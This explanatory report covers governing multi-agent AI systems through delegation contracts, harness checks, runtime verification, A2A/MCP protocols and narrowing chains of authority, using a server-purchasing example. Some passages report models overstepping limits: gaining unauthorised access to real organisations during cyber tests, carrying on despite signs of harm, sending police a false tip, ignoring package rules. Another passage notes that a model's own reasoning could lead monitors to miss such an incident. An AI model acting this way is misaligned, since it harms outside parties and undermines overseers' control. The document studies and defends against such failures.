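# Governing multi-agent AI ecosystems, from the single agent to the open network

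## What multi-agent ecosystems are and the five levels of governing them

A multi-agent ecosystem is a group of AI agents whose actions affect one another, together with the services and infrastructure they share. The agents may all belong to one company, meet on a platform that several companies use, or find each other on the open internet, where they have no common owner or rules. Governing such an ecosystem means deciding what its agents may do, monitoring them, stopping them when necessary, and settling who is responsible for the outcome.

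In this report, an agent is a system that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through a task in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses this loop as the test for an agent, so a program that sends a model one prompt and files the answer is not an agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is ultimately accountable for its actions.

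Two agents become a multi-agent system when something links them. The link can be a message or a call from one program to another. It can also be a file that both agents edit, so agents can affect each other without sending each other messages. An ecosystem also includes ordinary software and shared infrastructure, such as payment systems and records of who owns which agent.

Reid and colleagues define governance as the standing capabilities, controls and arrangements through which a principal directs, constrains and oversees its agents and remains accountable for what they do. The definition starts from a single principal, but ecosystems often have many principals, and in those cases no single principal's governance covers the whole ecosystem.

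### A company that buys servers

A company might buy server hardware through three agents of its own. A request agent turns employees' requests into specifications. A sourcing agent looks for suppliers, collects quotes and compares them. A purchasing agent places the order and arranges payment, and it may spend up to $50,000 per order without a person's approval. Suppliers run sales agents that answer enquiries, quote prices and negotiate. The company is the principal of its three agents, and each supplier is the principal of its own sales agent. The buyer and supplier both want a sale, but they want different prices.

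Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) also use procurement as one of their cases in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, a manifesto by ten researchers. They warn that a purchasing agent may stay within its technical permissions and still exceed what the organisation meant to delegate.

### Why safe agents can fail together

Suppose the company tests its sourcing agent and its purchasing agent separately, and both pass. The sourcing agent recommends the best offer it finds and leaves the final check of the supplier to whoever places the order. The purchasing agent orders from whichever supplier is recommended, assuming it has already been vetted. Each agent's behavior is sensible if the other checks the supplier, but together they buy from suppliers that nobody has checked.

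In an earlier report, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, put the general point in a sentence: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways in which a group can fail even when one organisation controls every member:

- errors pass from agent to agent;
- a receiver misreads a message, or the sender leaves something out;
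- agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses;
- agents defer to one another's mistakes and take the agreement for confirmation;
- an agent wrongly assumes what another knows or wants;
- agents pursue objectives that make sense one by one and harm the whole.

Training each model better does not remove the problem. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that current safety methods govern how one model responds to one input, but not how several models behave together. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that answered correctly alone could go wrong in a team, and the team's safety depended on its weakest member.

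Some of this is familiar from human organisations, which also have to coordinate imperfect people. They give each role only the permissions it needs, require different people to initiate and approve a payment, and vet their suppliers. Reid and colleagues think companies can extend these habits to agents. Other habits fail with agents, which act faster than a supervisor can step in. One flawed specification can also produce a thousand agents with the same flaw, whereas a thousand employees would make different mistakes. And the threat of dismissal would not deter an agent that exists only for one task.

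### Five levels

If a failure can come from the way agents combine, a company has to govern more than each agent on its own. Beheshti and colleagues name five levels of governance: the individual agent, the interaction between an agent and a service, the workflow, the organisation and the ecosystem. They come from service-oriented computing, the branch of software engineering that builds systems from independent services which find and call one another through published contracts. They treat agents as services, so the second level also covers interactions between agents. Their manifesto lists the levels in one sentence without saying what belongs to each, so this report fills them in for the buying company.

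At the level of the **individual agent**, the company controls which tools one agent may use, how much it may spend, and which actions need a person's consent. For example, the purchasing agent, told to replace failed servers, might add a three-year service plan because the supplier's offer includes one. The total stays under $50,000, and the payment system accepts it. The company can detect the fault only by comparing the agent's action with its mandate. To make this possible, Beheshti and colleagues propose a delegation contract, which states what the agent may do and for how long, and a harness, which is the software around the model that can log or block its actions.

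**The interaction.** The sourcing agent asks a supplier's sales agent for delivery within 30 days. The sourcing agent counts from the date of the order, while the sales agent counts from the date of payment. Both keep to their mandates and act correctly on what they understood, so inspecting either one alone would reveal no fault. Governance at this level must therefore cover the exchange itself: the format of messages, the meaning of their terms, proof of who sent them, and how much authority passes along with a task.

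**The workflow.** A purchase involves several handoffs, in which one agent passes a task or its results to another. The sourcing agent chooses a quote of $41,000 over a rival's $43,000. The company takes nine days to approve the purchase, but the quote expires after seven, so the purchasing agent orders at the supplier's list price of $48,000, which is within its spending limit. Every agent does its own job and every message is clear, yet the company pays $5,000 more than the offer it turned down. Only someone who follows the purchase from request to order would notice. Governing the workflow means controlling the order of the steps, where checks take place, and what halts the process.

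**The organisation.** Two departments each run such a workflow, and in the same week each orders $45,000 worth of the same servers. Neither workflow contains an error, and neither order needs a person's approval, so the company spends $90,000 without anyone's consent, perhaps on twice the hardware it needs. It can discover this only if it knows which agents it has, who owns them and what they have ordered in total.

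**The ecosystem.** News of a memory-chip shortage reaches the sourcing agents of several hundred companies at once. Many of the agents run on the same few models, and most of them order early. Each order is reasonable on its own, but together they empty the suppliers' stock and push up the price, which then looks like proof of the shortage. Reid and colleagues list this risk factor as correlated decision-making at scale. No buyer can see the pattern from its own records. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically slows trading when orders pass a set limit, might help, but only a marketplace operator could install one.

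How to divide the work of governing among these levels is an open problem. Beheshti and colleagues put it first among their research questions on governance, asking which architectures suit multi-agent ecosystems and how they would handle the tension between agents' autonomy and organisational control. They don't answer the question. Their manifesto does contain a reference architecture, a stack of six software layers that runs from human delegation at the top to tools at the bottom. But governance is a plane that cuts across all six layers, and the design does not use the five levels.

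### How far authority reaches

A company may know what to govern but lack the power to do it. The buying company can rewrite its purchasing agent's instructions immediately, but it has no control over a supplier's sales agent. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers, based on the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent in the system. The company's three agents are governed this way as long as they deal only with each other. Renting an agent from a vendor does not change that, because the company keeps authority over the system even if the vendor implements some of the controls.

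Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents by rules they have all accepted. The company and its suppliers might join a purchasing platform whose operator admits members, sets the message formats and settles disputes. Each member governs its own agents, and the members trust one another because the platform mediates between them.

In an open environment, no single authority governs all the interacting agents. The sourcing agent finds a sales agent on the internet that nobody vouches for. Reid and colleagues recommend starting from distrust, which means containing every interaction and verifying every claim. Common standards can still emerge if enough participants adopt them voluntarily.

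An organisation chooses its tier by deciding where its agents may operate, and the choice depends little on technical skill. It can also move to another tier without noticing. For example, the purchasing agent may send its orders to a salesperson whom the supplier later replaces with an agent. The company has changed nothing, but its system now includes an agent it does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn against overlooking this kind of change in systems designed for a human on the other side.

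Level and reach vary independently. For the buying company they combine as follows:

| Level | Singular: its own three agents | Federated: a shared purchasing platform | Open: sales agents found on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | Company sets every agent's limits | Each member limits its own agents, within platform rules | Company limits only its own agents |
| Interaction | Company fixes formats and meanings | Platform rules fix them for all members | Public standards offer a format; company checks the content |
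| Workflow | Company can trace and halt a purchase from end to end | Each member sees its part; a shared log can join the parts | Company's view ends where the order leaves |
| Organisation | Company lists all agents and their owners | Each member lists and answers for its own | Company lists its own; others may have no known owner |
| Ecosystem | Company can stop the whole system | Operator can slow trading or suspend a member | Nobody can stop the whole system |

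The company controls two of the five levels wherever it operates: its individual agents and its own organisation. It loses control of interactions, workflows and the ecosystem as it moves to the right, where it depends on agreements with others or on public infrastructure.

Reid and colleagues then examine four practices that come under strain when agents interact:

- *Attribution* assigns responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it.
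- *Authorisation* makes sure that each agent acts on a mandate from a principal.
- *Oversight* keeps agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and step in.
- *Evaluation* establishes whether the agents, and the system they form, are fit for purpose, before deployment and throughout their use.

### How common such systems are

Most organisations are still in the first column of the table, and many have barely entered it. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents. They found that, as of mid-2026, organisations owned several agents but rarely connected them deliberately. They thank ten people for these conversations, so their findings are an informed impression rather than a measurement.

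Two kinds of deployment dominated. Inside organisations, agents help staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program can check the output. Coding tools are the main exception to the rule about connections, since they start worker agents that handle parts of a task in parallel. For customer service, organisations use agents with narrow duties and strict guardrails. One agent may route a query to a specialist, but often only one is active at a time, and it receives the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. There were no observed cases yet of an organisation deliberately linking agents from different business functions through explicit protocols, but consumers' personal agents had begun to use services that companies had built for people.

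Surveys show that agents are spreading, mostly in large companies. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). These figures don't distinguish a company with fifty unconnected agents from one whose agents work as a linked team. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority run it in meaningful production, and multi-agent systems at scale are "rarer still".

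The software vendor Databricks reported that use of multi-agent systems among its customers grew by 327% in four months, which seems to conflict with the evidence above. iStart's *AI agents are booming, deployments are not* notes that the vendor's numbers are vague, usually bare percentages. Growth of that size from a very small base would be consistent with the earlier evidence.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of working systems, found few agents that serve other agents. The researchers surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the systems whose users they could classify, 92.5% served people and about 8% served other software. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. The sample leans towards the researchers'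 own professional networks, and they advise against reading its figures as fixed rates.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets an organisation publish an agent card, a machine-readable description of an agent, at a standard web address. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains on the open internet for such cards and collected 310, about one for every 116,000 domains. The count misses agents that companies keep on internal networks or list only in private registries. But a sourcing agent that looked for server suppliers this way in late 2026 would have had very few agents to choose from.

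## Governing the individual agent: mandate, permissions and runtime checks

A company has authority over its own agents wherever they operate, so it can govern each of them without anyone else's cooperation. For the purchasing agent, this means writing down its mandate, limiting its access to match, and checking each action before it takes effect.

### One order, from proposal to execution

The model inside an agent produces text, so it cannot buy anything by itself. Some of this text is a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with. Reid and colleagues explain that the harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model. If the agent has no other way to act, every action passes through the harness, which is ordinary software that the company can program to refuse.

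Take the purchasing agent that adds a service plan when told to replace failed servers. Its model proposes this call:

`place_order(supplier = "Northfield", items = "4 servers, 3-year service plan", total = 46200)`

The harness identifies the agent, finds its delegation contract and checks the call against it. Northfield is an approved supplier, the total is below $50,000 and the contract is still in force. But the contract covers only hardware, and the order includes a service plan. The harness would have allowed an order for the servers alone. Instead, it can block the order and return the reason to the model, which may then propose just the servers. It can also remove the service plan from the order, though this is risky if Northfield's price for the servers depended on the plan. Or it can escalate, holding the order until a person decides. In every case, it logs the proposed call, the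 rule that applied, the decision and the result.

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a design from the software vendor SuperAgentX AI, write such a check as a function:

$$\text{Eval}(q, \Pi) = (d, \Gamma)$$

Here *q* is the request, which records who is asking, the action, the thing it affects and the context. Π is the set of policies in force, *d* is the decision, and Γ is a set of obligations attached to the decision, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. Obligations let the company set conditions on an action instead of only permitting or forbidding it.

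### The delegation contract

Besides what an agent may do and for how long, a delegation contract as Beheshti and colleagues define it sets out the constraints on the agent, whether its authority can be revoked and who is accountable. How to formalise these terms is one of their open research questions. A contract for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Term | Contract | What the harness does |
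|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent, running copy 17 | Accepts only the credential of this copy |
| Accountable owner | Helen Marsh, head of IT purchasing | Refuses to start an agent without a named owner |
| Purpose | Replace failed servers in the main data centre | Matches the order to an open request, but cannot judge whether it makes sense |
| Scope | Server hardware from approved suppliers; no services or recurring charges | Compares items and supplier with lists |
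| Spending limit | $50,000 per order and $120,000 in total; the owner must approve anything above | Checks the order and keeps a running total |
| Duration | 1 to 31 January 2027 | Checks the date |
| Revocation | The owner or the security team, at any time | Checks before every call that the contract is still valid |
| Onward delegation | None | Rejects calls from other agents under this contract |

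The second spending limit prevents the agent from splitting a $200,000 purchase into five orders of $40,000. Revocation works only if the harness checks the contract at each call. If it checks only when the agent starts, an agent in the middle of a long task keeps its old authority. Even with a check at each call, revocation stops future orders but doesn't undo one that the supplier has already shipped. Beheshti and colleagues ask that people be able to reverse an agent's actions "where technically feasible", and for purchases, feasibility depends on the supplier's terms.

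The contract should also determine which tools and data the agent can reach. The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. The sourcing agent can request quotes but has no payment tool, so it cannot make a payment even if it misreads its instructions. The purchasing agent can read the list of approved suppliers but cannot edit it. If it could, it might add a supplier and then order from it, and both steps would pass the check.

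### An identity for each running copy

The company may run several copies of the purchasing agent at once, each working on a different request under its own contract. If they all log in to the ordering system with the same key and one copy orders forty servers instead of four, the log won't show which copy placed the order or under which contract. The company also can't cut off the faulty copy without stopping the others, because they all depend on that key.

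A shared key also undermines the limits. It must carry every permission that any copy needs, so each copy gets more permissions than its own contract grants. And the harness cannot keep a running total for one contract if it cannot match orders to that contract.

The company can avoid these problems by issuing each copy its own credential, valid from when the copy starts until its task ends. Beheshti and colleagues want responsible people and regulators to be able to trace every action back through the agent's decisions to the person who delegated the task. A separate credential identifies the agent, and the owner's name identifies a person who can decide whether to stop the agent and who answers for what it bought.

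But identity establishes only who is acting, and a correctly identified agent can still place the wrong order. Raghav and colleagues point out that whether to allow an action also depends on which tools the agent is using, which policies apply and what it must do to comply with them.

### Why instructions in the prompt are not enough

The company could put the whole contract in the agent's prompt, the written instructions given to the model, and rely on the model to follow it. This takes little work and often succeeds. But the model may misread a rule or lose track of it during a long task. It may also obey contrary instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

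*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found agents disregarding plain rules in software packages that companies had published for agents to use. A Databricks package required agents to stop immediately if a required program was missing or outdated, but one agent carried on after its version check did not return the result it needed. An agent using a Microsoft package overwrote an existing file despite a rule never to do so. The researchers had replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged commands, so the commands did not reach live services.

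In an assessment of 9 September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic first concluded that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, because they wrote this in their reasoning. It later judged this conclusion too generous, finding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. For the most serious incident, Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

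The same model also misbehaved when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These were hacking exercises, run without the safeguards Anthropic ships with its products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. They provide little evidence of how often a purchasing agent would break its rules, but they show that a model's account of its own situation is a poor basis for deciding whether to let it act. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

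*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks, avoids this weakness. Its gate ignores the model's claims and takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the purchasing agent writes that a supplier has passed vetting, such a gate looks for the vetting tool's result and blocks the order if there is none. The gate decides in microseconds, while using a second language model as the checker takes far longer. *NOMOS* reports that a rebuilt version of one such system added 74% to the running time of simulated airline tasks.

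Fixed checks may even help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few small checks before execution raised the task success rate because they stopped actions that would have corrupted the database beyond recovery. In the server example, the agent can try again after an order is blocked, but it may not be able to correct a wrong order that goes through.

### Rules for single actions

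Someone still has to write the checks. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for the purpose. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. Their own example makes an agent ask for confirmation before it transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. In the same form, a rule against unwanted service plans would be:

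```
rule @inspect_order
trigger place_order
check includes_service
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The company supplies `includes_service` as a short function that returns true or false. A rule with several conditions takes effect only if all of them are true. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, run a preset action, or return the problem to the model so that it can propose something else. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

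Wang and colleagues tested the language on an agent that writes and runs code, using 30 risky requests for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the fault the request had asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the attempts. They did poorly on code that leaks secrets indirectly, flagging 3 of 25 programs. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

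In a second test, an agent controlling a robotic arm received household tasks. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. The rules also slightly reduced the share of safe tasks it completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took between one and three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

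These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they then tested. The experiments therefore show that the language can express and enforce such rules, but not that a company would think of the right ones in advance. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a tenth of the examples, those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining examples. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Another was too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

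### Rules about the whole run

Many sensible rules for a purchase depend on what happened earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies into four classes, which for the purchasing agent could look like this:

- The current action is enough to decide: no order may exceed $50,000.
- The decision depends on earlier events: the agent may order only from a supplier that has passed vetting.
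- The timing of those events matters: the quote must be no more than seven days old.
- The decision depends on the meaning of free text: the supplier's message must not commit the company to further purchases.

AgentSpec works best on the first class, because it judges each action when the agent proposes it. VIGIL, which Li and colleagues published a year later, checks the proposed action against the full record of the run. The vetting rule would take this form in its logic:

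$$\Box(\text{order}(s) \Rightarrow \Diamond^{-}\text{vetted}(s))$$

The box means "at every point in the run" and the diamond "at some earlier point". Every order the agent places with a supplier *s* must follow a successful check of *s*. A check of a different supplier does not count, even if the agent treats it as sufficient.

VIGIL first converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules. VIGIL then applies the rules without the language model, using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the proposed action contradicts a rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the call at fault.

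Li and colleagues compared four checkers on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a policy. Besides VIGIL and AgentSpec, they tested Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls, and a language model that read the whole record of each run and gave a verdict.

| Checker | Violations found (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
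| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL's lead is partly due to the test set, which the researchers built around violations that span several actions. In two public test sets, a single action is usually enough to reveal the violation. On a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, VIGIL scored 94.2% to AgentSpec's 91.9% on one of these sets and 96.3% to 96.0% on the other. A company whose rules all concern single orders would gain little from the more complex system.

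VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. Translating the policy took 4.1 of those seconds, and a company could do that once and store the result. The check itself took 0.27 seconds, which is far slower than AgentSpec but negligible for an order for servers.

VIGIL's errors came from two sources. In one run, an agent started a script that archived a file and deleted the original without the required check in between. VIGIL missed the violation because both steps happened inside the script and it registered only one call. In another run, the translation of a rule about bulk calendar changes dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

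### Actions that no rule foresaw

Enforcing rules outside the model deals with an agent that disobeys them, but does not help when a rule is missing. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A gate that enforced these prohibitions literally could have let the tip through.

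The incident was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which rates their real-world impact as minimal. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour, which in effect blocked misuses it could not list.

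A company can go further and forbid everything it has not expressly permitted. This catches unforeseen actions, but it also blocks harmless ones that nobody thought to list. All 47 of Progent's false alarms were of this kind. The approach works better for the purchasing agent, which needs only a few actions, than for an agent that does open-ended research.

Companies can find some gaps and false alarms in draft rules by running them over records of past work before enforcing them. If the check is fixed, the results accurately preview its decisions at runtime. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applied a fixed check to 2,975 recorded tool calls, and the check's decision on each call was the same whether it judged the completed run or simulated checking the call before execution.

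### Permitted but not intended

An agent can also stay within its access and its written rules and still do something its principal never wanted. In one of the September incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. The prompt did not specify which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that a clear statement of scope would probably have helped, though it could not guarantee obedience. Blocking internet access would have removed the opportunity to attack the company.

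The purchasing agent could make a less obvious mistake of this kind. It might order four servers from Northfield for $41,000, within every limit in its contract, a week after the IT department decided to close the data centre they are for. Because the request is still open, the order passes the harness's checks. A rule could cover this case once somebody had thought of it, but it wouldn't cover other cases nobody had foreseen. Someone who knows the purpose of the purchase needs to review the order, and the log should show that person the request, the contract and the agent's proposal together.

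## Governing interactions: messages, delegation and revocation

A harness can check what one agent does, but it cannot verify that the agent receiving a message understood it as the sender meant it, or that the agent sending a request was authorized to make it. Both problems arise as soon as the company's agents hand work to each other, and they are harder to solve when a supplier's agent is involved.

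### What A2A and MCP standardise

Two open protocols cover part of this. Agents can use Agent2Agent (A2A) to give work to another agent and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to use a tool. For example, the sourcing agent could ask Northfield's sales agent for a quote over A2A, and the purchasing agent could reach the company's ordering system over MCP.

A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). It standardises the agent card, the message, the task (a piece of work with its own ID and status) and the artifact (the task's result) (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The sourcing agent's message opens a task at Northfield. The sales agent can pause the task to ask for more input or authorisation, and the task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The sourcing agent sees these states but not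 the sales agent's model, tools or plan.

MCP gives the model each tool's name and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. Before the current version, dated 28 July 2026, a client had to open a session with a server and attach the session's ID to every later request. Now each request contains everything the server needs, as Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes. A server that has to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an ID to pass back in later calls. A server may ask the user for input only while it is processing a request, so every such question traces back to something the user or the agent started.

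Neither protocol settles how much authority a message carries. Beheshti and colleagues call them "scaffolds, not foundations", because companies still have to work out what a delegation means. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that A2A outlines how agents should prove who they are but leaves open how to restrict agents further down a chain. MCP's July version tightened how a client logs in to a server, but *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a blog post by the security vendor Tigera, notes that delegation, audit and the agent's own identity remain outside the specification.

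### How an empty field stops a wrong purchase

An A2A message can contain structured data or plain text. Suppose an employee at a branch office tells the request agent that two servers have failed and need replacing by the end of January. The request agent writes to the sourcing agent: "Replace two failed servers by 29 January."

This is accurate, but it leaves out where the servers should go. Most of the company's servers are in racks in the main data centre, so the sourcing agent assumes these will be too and gets quotes for rack servers delivered there. Nothing in the message contradicts this, and the purchasing agent places the order. The company now owns two servers that are at the wrong address and that the branch office could not install anyway, because it has no racks.

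With a structured handoff, the request agent has to fill in a form:

```
{ "item": "server",
  "quantity": 2,
  "form_factor": null,
  "delivery_site": null,
  "deadline": "2027-01-29" }
```

Ordinary software compares the form with its schema, finds two required fields empty, and rejects the handoff with an error that names them. The request agent asks the employee, who answers "tower" and "branch office". The sourcing agent starts work only once both fields are filled, so it can't guess at them.

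Reid and colleagues give a similar example, in which a contractor needs a flight to Sydney. The booking agent receives a free-text request, assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective technical measures a company can take. They cite GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability", a judgement based on practice rather than a controlled comparison.

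The July version of MCP also allows conditions in a tool's schema, so the company could require a form factor for servers but not for cables. This keeps the form short, which gives agents little reason to enter filler.

The weak point of this method is that agents can enter filler. The request agent could write "main data centre" in the empty field to get the form accepted, and the schema would allow it. The company can reduce the risk by telling agents to leave unknown fields empty and by logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received, which Reid and colleagues also recommend. A reviewer can then see that no employee named the site.

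### One deadline, two dates

A message can have every field filled in and still be misunderstood. The sourcing agent sends Northfield a request with the deadline 29 January, meaning the day the servers must arrive. Northfield's sales agent reads it as the day they must leave the warehouse. Delivery takes three working days, so the servers arrive on 3 February. Checking the message against the schema cannot catch this error, because the field contains a valid date.

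Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of such a mismatch. A dishonest counterparty could also exploit the ambiguity. Reid and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary, which a purchasing platform can define in its rules for all members. Strangers on the open internet share no such rules, so the company has to define the term in the message, for example by naming the field `arrives_at_site_by`.

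They also suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a structured form before either commits. This works only if the confirmation contains more detail than the original message. If both agents repeat "deadline: 29 January", the two confirmations match and the misunderstanding remains. But if the sales agent has to state the dispatch and arrival dates separately, the company's software can compare 3 February with the date in the request and stop the order.

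### Authority that can only shrink

A clear message does not establish that its sender has the authority to make the request. The delegation contract in the previous section avoided this problem by forbidding the purchasing agent to take orders from other agents. If the company now lets its agents delegate to one another, it needs a rule for how authority passes from one agent to the next.

Let *A(k)* be the set of actions that the agent at step *k* may take, and let *A(0)* be the authority of the person who starts the chain. At every step,

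$$A(k) \subseteq A(k-1)$$

An agent can therefore pass on all of its authority or part of it, but never more. The second half of the rule concerns time. Let $v_i(t)$ be 1 while the grant at step *i* is in force and 0 once it has expired or somebody has withdrawn it. The agent at step *n* may take action *a* at time *t* only if

$$a \in A(n) \quad \text{and} \quad v_1(t) = v_2(t) = \dots = v_n(t) = 1$$

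For the company's three agents, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Grant | Authority | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helen Marsh to the request agent | Server hardware from approved suppliers, up to $50,000 | 31 January |
| 2 | Request agent to the sourcing agent | Servers from Northfield or one rival, up to $45,000 | 22 January |
| 3 | Sourcing agent to the purchasing agent | Four servers from Northfield, up to $41,000 | 15 January |

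The sourcing agent still has no payment tool, so it can pass on the authority to buy but cannot use it. On 12 January the purchasing agent may order the four servers for $41,000. If Northfield raises the price to $43,000, the order fails, even though the sourcing agent's own limit would cover it. The sourcing agent can issue a new grant for $43,000, but one for $60,000 would be invalid. If Marsh withdraws the first grant on 13 January, an order on 14 January also fails, even though the purchasing agent's grant has a day left.

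The rule has a gap when one agent makes several grants. The request agent could give $45,000 each to two copies of the sourcing agent. Each grant is within the request agent's $50,000 limit, but together they allow $90,000. To close the gap, the company has to keep one running total for everything that descends from Marsh's grant. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps budgets and a history of each session for this kind of purpose.

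The same survey covers systems that enforce the narrowing cryptographically. One of them uses Macaroons, which are access tokens that any holder can restrict further. A one-way function works each new restriction into the token's signature, so a holder can make a narrower token but cannot recover a wider one. This guards only against widening, because a language model may still choose the scope. If the sourcing agent grants authority to buy the wrong four servers, the token is valid.

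Existing tools can do all of this inside one company, but doing it across companies is much harder. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, assumes that a person gives consent and that access passes in a single step from one application to one service. *AI Identity* (2026) found that when agent A delegates to B and B to C, no production-ready standard let every service along the way trace the authority back to the person who started it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard way to represent and check such chains. Until suppliers and buyers adopt a standard like this, Northfield can verify the agent it deals with but has to take the rest of the chain on trust.

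### The confused deputy

Another department runs a help-desk agent that answers employees' IT questions and has no authority to buy anything. It misreads a complaint about slow servers and tells the purchasing agent to order four new ones. The purchasing agent treats the message as a legitimate instruction and places the order with its own credential. The ordering system can detect only that a permitted agent made a permitted purchase.

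Security engineers call it the confused deputy problem when an agent with permission acts for one without it. The problem is much older than language models, but Reid and colleagues think agents built on these models are particularly prone to it, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

The company can remove most of the danger by giving the purchasing agent no general authority to buy. Instead, the agent uses the narrow grant that arrives with each request, and the ordering system checks that this grant traces back to Marsh. The help-desk agent has no such grant to pass on, so its request fails. It also cannot get around the rule by starting a new agent with wider permissions, because it cannot give that agent any authority it lacks itself.

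Reid and colleagues add that the check should happen at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. A message saying that Marsh has approved the order does not replace the grant.

The credential also has to show who is acting. If the purchasing agent logged in as Marsh, it would have too many permissions and the log would be misleading, as with a shared key. South wants delegation to replace such impersonation. The agent would present a token naming both Marsh, who granted the authority, and itself, so the system could apply the narrower limits and log both names.

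Suppliers have an interest in this too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that let an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that this person has permitted the action. Each party should verify the other. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent. Without mutual authentication, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false claims. Similarly, someone posing as Northfield could collect the company's payment.

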